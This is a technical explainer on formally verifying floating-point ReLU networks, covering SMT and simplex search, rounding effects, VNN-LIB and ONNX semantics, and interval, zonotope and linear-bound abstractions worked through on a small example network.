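# Formal verification of floating-point ReLU networks: SMT-based search, simplex-based methods and sound abstraction

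## What a verifier proves about a ReLU network

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove that the network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a stated set, not only the inputs someone has tried. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a property, and returns a proof, a counterexample (an allowed input whose output violates the property) or "unknown". Much of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged, and this simplicity makes exact reasoning possible. One of the best-known test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of the system's 45 prototype networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

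### Layers, neurons and phases

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. Write h_0 for the input vector. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix W_i, adds a bias vector c_i, and applies the ReLU to each entry of the result:

z_i = W_i h_(i−1) + c_i

h_i = max(0, z_i)

Each entry of z_i is the pre-activation of one neuron, which is its weighted sum plus bias before the ReLU is applied. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. The weights and biases are fixed by training before verification starts, so they are constants in the verification problem and only the input varies.

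A neuron is in its active phase when its pre-activation is positive, and it outputs that value unchanged. It is in its inactive phase when its pre-activation is negative, and it outputs zero. At exactly zero both phases give the same output, so the choice is a convention; *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) counts zero as active. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, each max(0, z) becomes either z or 0, and the network reduces to one affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) on the region of inputs that produce those phases. Maximizing this function under linear constraints is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

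Katz and colleagues point out that a naive case split on n ReLUs produces up to 2^n subproblems. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90.

A restricted input set removes many of these cases. Suppose a verifier has computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's pre-activation, valid for all allowed inputs. By the usual definition, given in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026), the neuron is stable if l ≥ 0, because it is then always active, or if u ≤ 0, because it is then always inactive. It is unstable if l < 0 < u. A neuron with bounds [0.3, 1.7] needs no case split, but one with bounds [−0.2, 1.7] must be either split or approximated. Stability also depends on how tight the bounds are. If the second neuron's true range is [0.1, 1.5], sufficiently tight bounds would make it stable. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025),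 the worst case for an exact method grows as 2^U, where U is the number of unstable ReLUs, so stabilising a single neuron halves it.

### Properties, and why testing cannot settle them

A property consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and it holds if the network's output f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. In ordinary software verification, these two parts are called the precondition and the postcondition. Albarghouthi (2021) remarks in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write a formula for what it means to recognise a cat. People therefore verify narrower requirements that a good network should meet.

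The most common property is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every input within a small distance ε of an input x0 that it classifies correctly. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the input set X is a box around x0. The output condition is that the correct label's score exceeds every other score. In an example of Albarghouthi's, x0 is a handwritten digit of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1. Controllers need a different kind of property. For ACAS Xu, which chooses the advisory with the lowest score, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the system's own aircraft.

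Testing evaluates the network at chosen points of X. Over the real numbers X is infinite, so no finite list of tests can cover it. The deployed network accepts only finitely many floating-point inputs, so exhaustive testing is possible in principle. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, recommend it for functions of one 32-bit input or two 16-bit inputs. It is infeasible for a 784-pixel image, since even two 32-bit inputs between −1 and 1 allow about 4.5 × 10^18 pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 140 years to try them all.

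Testers can also search for failures instead of enumerating inputs. The usual tool, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an allowed input and follows the network's gradient step by step towards a wrong answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance while resisting attack everywhere else. They kept only the planted counterexamples that neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, nor AutoAttack, a set of several attacks, could find. The remaining 206 are failures of the networks as executed in floating point. In the two networks where they measured it, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified input was only 0.00026 and 0.00073, in input boxes that extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction.

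Zhou and colleagues built their networks to defeat attacks, so the count doesn't show how often such points occur in ordinary networks. A verifier must still rule them out. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

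Verifiers usually work on the negated property, which asks whether some x in X has an output outside Y. If such an input exists, the constraints are satisfiable, the verdict is sat, and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the verdict is unsat and the property holds. Newcomers often confuse the two verdicts because unsat is the good outcome. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, follows the same convention. Its specification files define what a counterexample would be, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Showing that a specification is unsatisfiable therefore counts as a proof.

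A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict, either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can be useless, since a program that returns "unknown" for every property is sound. The verification problem is NP-complete, and every known complete verifier takes exponential time in the worst case.

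The literature does not use "sound" and "complete" uniformly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, a search for counterexamples that reports success whenever it finds none is complete, though it is not sound. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Bunel and colleagues apply "unsound" to methods that can only refute false properties, which would elsewhere be called testing or falsification.

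A soundness claim must also specify the network's arithmetic. Most verifiers aim to be sound for the idealised network over the real numbers, but this does not make them sound for the deployed network, which rounds its intermediate results.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Both inputs range over [−1, 1] and all biases are zero.

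a = x1 + x2

b = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The pre-activations a and b can each take any value from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four combinations of phases.

| Phase of a | Phase of b | Inputs in this case | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
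| inactive | active | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, x2 cancels because (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The four regions cover the whole input square, so the true maximum of y over the real numbers is 2. The two neurons cannot reach 2 together, because a = 2 only at (1, 1), where b = 0, and b = 2 only at (1, −1), where a = 0.

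The property "y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input" is true because the maximum of y is 2, so a complete verifier should return unsat for the negation, y > 2.5. With the stricter limit y ≤ 1.9, the verdict changes to sat, and the input (1, 0) is a counterexample because it gives y = 2. A verifier has to reach these verdicts without listing all phase combinations, because a network of useful size has too many to list.

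Abstraction pushes a simple shape, such as a box of lower and upper bounds, through the network layer by layer, keeping it large enough to contain every true value. If the final shape satisfies the property, so does the network, but a shape that is too large leaves the question open. In the example, the crudest boxes let both neurons reach 2 at once, so y might be 4 and the limit of 2.5 remains unproved. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a logical search over cases with a procedure for arithmetic constraints, search over the phases instead, as do extensions of the simplex method for linear programs. They assume a phase for a neuron, check whether the remaining constraints still allow a counterexample, and backtrack if they do not. Branch and bound combines the two ideas by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each case by abstraction, and splitting further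 only where the bounds are too weak. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, rate branch and bound with optimisable linear bounds as the most effective current approach. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, works this way.

### Floating-point numbers

The table above is a proof in real arithmetic, which treats x1, x2 and every intermediate value as exact, but computers store approximations. A binary floating-point number has the form M × 2^k, where M, the significand, is an integer of limited length and the exponent k sets the scale, as the power of ten does in 6.02 × 10^23. The IEEE 754 standard defines the common formats, including binary32 (single precision), which has a 24-bit significand, and binary64 (double precision), which has a 53-bit one. Manino and colleagues note that mainstream machine-learning libraries such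 as PyTorch and TensorFlow use binary32 by default.

The gap between adjacent floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. For example, a toy format with three significant binary digits has the values 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 between 1 and 2, then moves in steps of 0.5 from 2 to 4 and steps of 1 from 4 to 8. In binary32, the gap just above 1 is 2^-23. Just above 2^24 the gap is 2, so the format cannot represent odd integers there.

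The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls into one of these gaps. IEEE 754 requires each basic operation to return the exact result, rounded by default to the nearest floating-point number, or in a tie to the neighbour whose significand is even. Ties occur easily in the example network. In binary32, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^-24, the exact value of a lies halfway between 1 and 1 + 2^-23. Their significands are 2^23, which is even, and 2^23 + 1, so the computed a is 1 and x2 has no effect. With x2 = 3 × 2^-24 there is also a tie, but the even neighbour is the upper one, so a becomes 1 + 2^-22.

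The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one such rounding can cause in the normal range, which in binary32 covers magnitudes from 2^-126 to about 3.4 × 10^38. It equals 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8, in binary32 and 2^-53, or about 1.1 × 10^-16, in binary64. For an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division with a result in that range,

computed result = exact result × (1 + e), with |e| ≤ u.

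Boldo and colleagues call this the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, and most rounding-error analysis uses it. Sums and differences that fall below the normal range are exact, but a product or quotient there may lose relative accuracy, and its error is then bounded only in absolute terms (by 2^-150 in binary32).

A sum can have a large relative error even when each operation has a small one. Szász and colleagues give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right. Binary32 cannot represent 2^24 + 1, which lies halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. The tie rounds to 2^24, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. In binary64 every step is exact and the answer is 1. The binary32 addition had a relative error below u and the subtraction was exact, but the final result has a relative error of 100%. If the subtraction comes first, as in 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, binary32 also gives 1. Floating-point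 addition is therefore not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. A pre-activation is a sum of this kind, with one term for each neuron in the previous layer plus the bias, so its computed value depends on the evaluation order as well as the format.

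## Stating the property and choosing the arithmetic

A verification job usually consists of two files, the trained network and the negated property. Neither fully determines the arithmetic, so whoever sets up the job has to decide whether a proof should cover the network over the real numbers, one particular floating-point program, or every result the deployed system might produce. These choices can lead to different verdicts on the same property, even for the example network.

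### The network file and the query

Most verifiers read networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that the main training libraries support. The ONNX specification describes a network as a graph without cycles. Each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication, to arrays of numbers, and constants called initializers hold the weights and biases. The graph also declares the name, element type and shape of each input and output. The example network needs three nodes. The first multiplies (x1, x2) by a 2 × 2 matrix to give a and b, the second applies the ReLU, and the third adds the two results.

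The property goes into a separate file in VNN-LIB, a query language with a syntax borrowed from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. Operators come first and indices start at zero, so (<= X[0] 1.0) means x1 ≤ 1. After a line giving the language version, the query for "y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input" is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

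(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

Four assertions describe the input box and the last describes the violation, so an input that satisfies all five is a counterexample.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever writes the query has to negate the property by hand, which is easy to get wrong. For a classifier of ten digits, the negation of robustness is an "or" of nine comparisons, one between each wrong label's score and the correct label's. Each comparison uses ≥ because a tie also violates the property. If the query used "and" instead, it would describe an input on which all nine wrong labels score at least as high as the correct one. The solver could then correctly return unsat for a network that is not robust.

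A compiler can do this step. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues specify a steering controller in metres. If the last two position readings are within 3.25 metres of the road's centre, then twice the current reading, minus the previous one, plus the controller's output must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. Their compiler turns this into two queries, one for each limit, and converts the metres into the network's own inputs, which run from 0 to 1. One resulting constraint is 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75, which is hard to recognise as a statement about a road. The difficulty of connecting proofs about such scaled numbers to proofs about the physical system, which Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap, exists whatever arithmetic the verifier uses.

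### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and each tool's parser accepted a slightly different language. Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, 2025), and VNN-COMP adopted it the following year. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a 2.0 version, although tools used the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained a construct they didn't support.

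*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a grammar, a type system and the mathematical meaning of each query, and formalises all three in the proof assistant Agda to check that they are consistent. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and there is no automatic conversion, even from a 16-bit to a 32-bit float, where nothing would be lost.

A query can also refer to hidden neurons or to several networks. Suppose the requirement is that y never decreases when x1 increases. That compares two runs of the same network, so the query declares it twice:

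```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

(The input bounds are omitted here for brevity.) The equal-to line means that both names refer to the same model file, so a solver can reuse bounds from one copy in the other. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one ONNX file, so they verified a different file from the one they would deploy.

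The example network has this property over the real numbers and in binary32, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Some other functions have it over the reals but not in binary32. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), an activation function that never decreases over the reals. In binary32, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

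### Three possible targets

Verification usually targets the network as a function over the real numbers. A proof covers every real input in the stated set, including points that no floating-point format can represent, and requires only the graph and the weights, with no knowledge of the deployment. However, neither a proof nor a counterexample is certain to carry over to the program that runs. Roy and colleagues allow such queries because so many existing solvers work this way, but only under the type "real", as in the listings above. Choosing that type explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding.

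A verifier can instead target the floating-point function that one known program computes. A proof then guarantees that the program gives an acceptable output for every representable input in the set. This requires much more information: the number format, the order of every sum, and how the program handles results that are too large or too small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, assumes rounding to nearest with ties to even and gradual underflow, which means that very small results lose precision step by step instead of becoming zero. Some runtimes do set them to zero, which requires different error constants. Ruling out overflow requires a separate argument. The ReLU adds no rounding error because max(0, z) is always either 0 or z.

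Bounding the output is fairly straightforward when the program's order of operations and precision are known. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives a sound bound for sums if it follows that order and precision and rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The guarantee applies only to that order and precision, and a different library, processor or batch size (the number of inputs processed together) can change the order of the additions.

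In many deployments the order also varies from one run to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs. Szász and colleagues then define the network's value as the set of all outputs that the environment can produce with non-zero probability. The property must hold for every output in that set, so a proof covers every run in that environment. To attempt a proof, a verifier needs a description of what the environment may do, including every order it may use, and even a sum of ten terms can be grouped in 34,459,425 ways.

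Bounds computed in one of these orders may not contain the results of another. In binary32, evaluating 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right is exact at every step and gives 2, so interval arithmetic in that order returns [2, 2]. If the program instead adds 2^24 to the first 1 and then adds the second 1, both sums are ties that round to 2^24, and the final result is 0. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not reliably find the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

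### A strict bound that fails in binary32

In the example, x1 is now restricted to at most 1 − 2^-24 (the largest binary32 number below 1), x2 stays in [−1, 1], and y must be strictly below 2. The negated property is (>= Y[0] 2.0).

The property is true over the reals because y is at most 2 − 2^-23 when both neurons are active and at most 2 − 2^-24 when only one is.

It is also true in binary64. When one neuron is active, y is a single rounded sum. Since binary64 can represent 2 − 2^-24 exactly and rounding preserves order, the computed sum cannot exceed that value. When both are active, three roundings each add an error of at most 2^-53, and their total is far too small to close a gap of 2^-23.

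In binary32 the property is false:

| x2, with x1 = 1 − 2^-24 | Exact y | Computed a | Computed b | Computed y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 2^-24 | 2 | −2^-24 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 − 2^-23 | 1.5 | 0.5 − 2^-24 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 − 2^-23 | 1 − 2^-24 | 1 − 2^-24 | 2 − 2^-23 |

With x2 = 1, the exact value of a is 2 − 2^-24, halfway between the neighbouring floats 2 − 2^-23 and 2. The significand of 2 is even, so the tie rounds up. With x2 = 0.5, the exact output is twice as far from the limit, but two ties round up, first in a and then in y.

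The decimal form of the constant can also change the verdict. VNN-LIB accepts only plain decimals, so 1 − 2^-24 becomes 0.999999940395355224609375. The shorter 0.99999994 rounds to the same binary32 number but is slightly smaller as an exact decimal. If it is read exactly, it excludes x1 = 1 − 2^-24 from the input set and changes the binary32 verdict from sat to unsat.

The property fails because its limit is within a rounding error or two of the true maximum. Replacing "below 2" with "at most 2" makes it true in binary32 as well. The original limit of 2.5 leaves a margin of 0.5, about eight million times 2^-24. In practice, the user can therefore bound the total rounding error, subtract it from the limit, and prove the stricter property over the reals. Here the three roundings add up to at most 3 × 2^-24, or about 1.8 × 10^-7. Trying to prove y < 2 − 1.8 × 10^-7 would produce a counterexample,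 which shows the user that the limit is too tight.

Rounding can also hide a violation. A wrong label may have a slightly higher score than the correct one in real arithmetic, but the computed scores may be equal. A property that accepts ties then holds for the program but not for the idealised network. In the ordinary image classifiers that Murray examined, most certified images had more margin than they needed, and a search at the usual perturbation sizes found no test image for which rounding invalidated the proof. But a verifier that uses only real arithmetic doesn't measure rounding error, so it cannot detect networks whose margins are too small, which researchers have deliberately built.

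### What ONNX leaves open

For x2 = 1, the format alone decides the outcome, but for x2 = 0.5 the outcome also depends on how the runtime rounds intermediate values. Given the same ONNX file, a runtime that keeps a and b in binary64 registers and rounds only the final output to binary32 returns 2 − 2^-23, which satisfies the property.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) distinguishes four levels at which a network can be specified, from most abstract to most detailed. The first is the mathematics. The second is the number format, including what happens when a result is out of range. The third is the order of the individual additions and multiplications. The fourth is the hardware's behaviour, such as whether it uses a fused multiply-add, which computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. A proof about one fixed program may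 need all four. According to the paper, ONNX specifies the mathematics, with some gaps, but falls short of the second level because it records data types without defining what happens to out-of-range results.

Much of this is deliberate. The ONNX specification prescribes no method of implementation, so one runtime may interpret the graph while another translates it into code or hardware. Runtimes can merge layers, and on a GPU they may switch between convolution algorithms that add terms in different orders. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that the meaning of an operator also depends on the version of the operator set. A user who needs the order of additions can sometimes measure it with tools such as FPRev, which, according to *TAO* (2025), can reconstruct it for a given software and hardware stack.

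The resulting differences are often small. Valot and colleagues took a 32-bit ReLU network that estimates loads on a helicopter and ran its ONNX version in several ways. Over 2,000 test inputs, the largest deviation from the original trained model was 3 × 10^-7 with a modified ONNX runtime on an Intel server and 7 × 10^-7 with generated C code on a PowerPC processor. Their requirements allowed deviations of up to 0.015. These measurements do not bound the deviation for all inputs.

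VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot fill the gap by itself. Roy and colleagues define the language relative to a "network theory", a list of what a model format must supply, including the exact function that each model computes. ONNX does not formally define that function. If a query uses "float32" instead of "real", the solver may no longer ignore rounding, but the order of operations remains unspecified. A working group is preparing a safety-related profile of ONNX with precise semantics. Jenn presents the group's initial results in *SONNX*, but as of May 2026 the group had announced no release date.

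### The implementation gap as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the ONNX object that a verifier analyses and the program that runs the implementation gap. They observe that most publications assume a guarantee for one extends to the other. They regard this as a problem of programming languages more than of search algorithms, because the tools for training, exporting, verifying and executing a network share no formal definition of what the network means. They favour a single language for the whole pipeline, with types expressive enough to state properties of the network and its floating-point numbers. None of the tools they compare has all five features they consider necessary, which include rigorous semantics and support for closing the implementation gap.

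A more immediate option, used by Manino and colleagues, is to write the network as a C program, which makes the format and the order of operations explicit. However, software verifiers scale poorly to programs of that size, and a C compiler may still fuse operations or use wider registers.

The argument is convincing about missing definitions, which VNN-LIB 2.0 has since supplied for the query. It is weaker on variation between runs, because a precise language does not fix the order in which parallel hardware adds numbers. Either the deployer has to enforce an order, which according to *TAO* reduces speed and takes engineering effort, or the proof has to cover every order the hardware might use.

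## Bounding every neuron by sound abstraction

Verifiers that push shapes through a network instead of exact values use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for ordinary programs. The aviation industry uses Astrée, an analyser based on this theory, to rule out run-time errors in C programs of up to a few million lines, with very few false alarms (Urban and Miné, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, 2021).

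An abstract domain is the family of shapes that the verifier may use, such as boxes. Each layer f also needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes a shape S and returns a shape containing f(x) for every x in S:

f(S) ⊆ f#(S)

A transformer that satisfies this condition is sound. Chaining sound transformers gives a sound transformer for the whole network, because the shape leaving one layer contains everything that can enter the next. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) proved this in *AI2* for networks with fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. The bounds in this section hold for the idealised network over the real numbers, unless a tool is described below as accounting for rounding.

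The choice of shape can decide whether a proof succeeds. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the first output is 2·x1 − x2, which must be at least −2. The smallest box around the points allows x1 = 0 together with x2 = 3, so it gives a lower bound of −3 and the proof fails. A zonotope, a symmetric shape with slanted sides, gives −2, which is just enough to prove the property. A general polyhedron gives −1, the true minimum, but polyhedra require far more computation than boxes.

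### Intervals

The interval domain stores one lower and one upper bound per neuron. For a pre-activation z = w1·h1 + … + wn·hn + c, where each hj lies between lj and uj, the upper bound uses uj wherever the weight wj is positive and lj wherever it is negative. The lower bound does the reverse. If the resulting bounds on z are [l, u], the bounds after the ReLU are [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Computing all the bounds requires only one pass through the network, so it takes about as long as running the network.

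In the example network, a and b both get the interval [−2, 2], each ReLU output gets [0, 2], and their sum y gets [0, 4]. Every step is exact except the final addition, which loses precision because intervals do not represent the dependence of a and b on the same inputs. The same loss occurs without any ReLU, since the interval for a + b is [−4, 4] even though a + b = 2·x1 always lies in [−2, 2].

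### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of these dependencies. It represents each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε1, ε2 and so on, each ranging between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share a symbol, which has the same value wherever it appears. Weighted sums of such expressions have the same form, so affine layers cause no loss.

The ReLU does cause a loss when the neuron is unstable. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose it between two parallel lines. If the pre-activation z has bounds l < 0 < u, their system DeepZ replaces the output h with

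h = λ·z + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −u·l / (2·(u − l)).

The new symbol ε_new lets h take any value between the lines λ·z and λ·z + 2μ. Other slopes between 0 and 1 are sound if the offset changes to match, but this slope minimises the area of the parallelogram. For smaller slopes the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which decreases as λ grows, and for larger slopes it is −λ·l·(u − l), which increases with λ, so the minimum is where the two formulas agree.

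In the example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so a = ε1 + ε2 and b = ε1 − ε2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, which gives λ = μ = 0.5:

ReLU(a) → 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3

ReLU(b) → 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4

y → 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4

The symbol ε2 cancels, which accounts for the dependency that interval arithmetic does not track. The absolute values of the remaining coefficients add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound gets worse. It is now negative because the lower of the two parallel lines runs below zero for negative z, even though a sum of ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

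Constrained zonotopes fix this by adding the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for every unstable neuron. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) credits this use of inequality constraints to Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall. In the example, constrained zonotopes give y in [0, 3]. However, a verifier then has to solve a linear program to find the bounds, instead of just adding up absolute values.

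Each unstable neuron adds one noise symbol, which the analysis must propagate through every later layer. Larger input boxes made more neurons unstable, so DeepZ took longer to run on them.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

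The last inequality is given by the chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle covers half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram and has the same upper edge. Writing these inequalities for every unstable neuron produces a linear program whose solution bounds the output. However, the triangles depend on l and u, so good bounds require solving further linear programs for the hidden neurons, which is slow in a large network.

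DeepPoly and CROWN avoid most of this computation by keeping one lower line and one upper line per neuron. The upper line is the chord. The lower line is h ≥ α·z, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if u is smaller, which minimizes the area between the lines.

The verifier then works backwards from the neuron it wants to bound. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, describe this back-substitution as a greedy way to solve the linear programs approximately. At each step it replaces the variables of one layer with their bounds in terms of the layer before, and it also evaluates the current expression using the numerical bounds already available. The best value found at any step is the result. For the upper bound on y:

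| Expression for the upper bound on y | Numerical bounds used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) | each ReLU output ≤ 2 | 4 |
| 0.5·a + 0.5·b + 2 | a ≤ 2 and b ≤ 2 | 4 |
| x1 + 2 | x1 ≤ 1 | 3 |

The improvement comes in the last row, where x2 cancels. Stopping a layer earlier would give no better bound than intervals.

The sign of each coefficient determines which line to substitute. If the output were ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), an upper bound would need the upper line for ReLU(a) and the lower line for ReLU(b).

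Once only inputs remain, the bound has the form A·x + d, where A is a row of coefficients. Its maximum over a box with centre x0 that extends ε in each direction is A·x0 + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the general formula for other distance measures. For a Euclidean ball, for example, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients replaces the sum of absolute values.

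Back-substitution amounts to a series of matrix multiplications, which suits graphics processors. It still takes a lot of computation, because the verifier repeats it for every layer and goes back to the input each time. Müller and colleagues report that the computation for n layers of N neurons each is of order n²·N³, so doubling the depth multiplies it by four and doubling the width by eight.

### Where the slack comes from, and what a failed proof means

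Zonotopes and linear bounds both prove y ≤ 3, but neither proves y ≤ 2.5, even though the true maximum is 2. The chord 0.5·a + 1 equals ReLU(a) only at a = −2 and a = 2, and it is too high by 1 at a = 0. At the input (1, 1), the chord for ReLU(a) is exact, but b is 0 and its chord gives 1 instead of 0. At (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1 and each chord gives 1.5 instead of 1. The two errors add up to exactly 1 everywhere on the edge x1 = 1.

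In general, the chord's largest error is −u·l / (u − l), so tight pre-activation bounds are very important. For the neuron with bounds [−0.2, 1.7] from the first section, the largest error is only about 0.18. Slack also accumulates with depth, because errors in one layer widen the computed bounds in the next, which enlarges the triangles there and can make stable neurons appear unstable.

An upper bound of 3 leaves open whether any output exceeds 2.5. The relaxation allows both ReLU outputs to be 1.5 at the input (1, 0), but running the network there gives y = 2. Urban and Miné call such a failure to prove a true property a false alarm. If the limit were 1.9, the property would be false, and evaluating the network at (1, 0) would produce a real counterexample. The input at which a relaxation reaches its maximum is therefore worth testing. If the test finds no counterexample, an incomplete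 method has to return "unknown", and a complete one splits the problem into cases to remove the slack.

The proof of y ≤ 3 applies to the real-valued network. Adding the rounding error bound of 3 × 2^-24 from the previous section gives an upper bound of about 3 + 1.8 × 10^-7 for the binary32 program.

### Optimising the slopes

Both neurons in the example have u = −l, so every lower slope α leaves the same area between the lines. The choice still affects what a verifier can prove. Suppose the property is y ≥ x1, which is true because the two ReLU outputs are at least a/2 and b/2, and these add up to x1. With slopes α1 for ReLU(a) and α2 for ReLU(b), substituting the lower lines gives

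y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2,

and the minimum over the input box is −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. If both slopes are 0, the bound is −1, and if both are 1, it is again −1. If both are 0.5, it is 0 and the property is proved. DeepPoly's rule never selects 0.5. Zonotopes use that slope here and succeed, although their enclosure of a ReLU never has a smaller area than DeepPoly's.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as parameters and searches for good ones. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, set out the computation for one layer. The verifier uses the bounds from earlier layers to compute an interval [l, u] for every pre-activation. It then replaces the weighted sum of ReLU outputs, c·ReLU(z), with a linear function that is no larger anywhere in those intervals:

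g(α)·z + h(α) ≤ c·ReLU(z)

For an unstable neuron with a positive weight ci, the term is ci·αi·zi. For a negative weight, the term comes from the chord, which has no free slope. The verifier then writes z in terms of the previous layer and continues backwards. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, so the search can use gradient ascent on α to raise the bound and can stop at any point without losing soundness.

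The best slopes depend on which bound is being computed. For the lower bound on y itself, setting both slopes to 0 is best because it gives y ≥ 0, whereas slopes of 1 give only 2·x1 ≥ −2 at the input layer. The slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN optimises hidden-layer and output bounds together.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

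Optimising slopes cannot reduce the upper bound of 3, because that bound uses only the chords. Solving the linear program with triangles exactly also gives 3, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 the triangle inequalities allow both ReLU outputs to be 1.5. Any convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU between −2 and 2 must contain the whole triangle, so no other convex relaxation of individual neurons can exclude this point. The pre-activation bounds cannot be tightened either, since [−2, 2] is exact for both neurons. This obstacle is called the single-neuron convex barrier.

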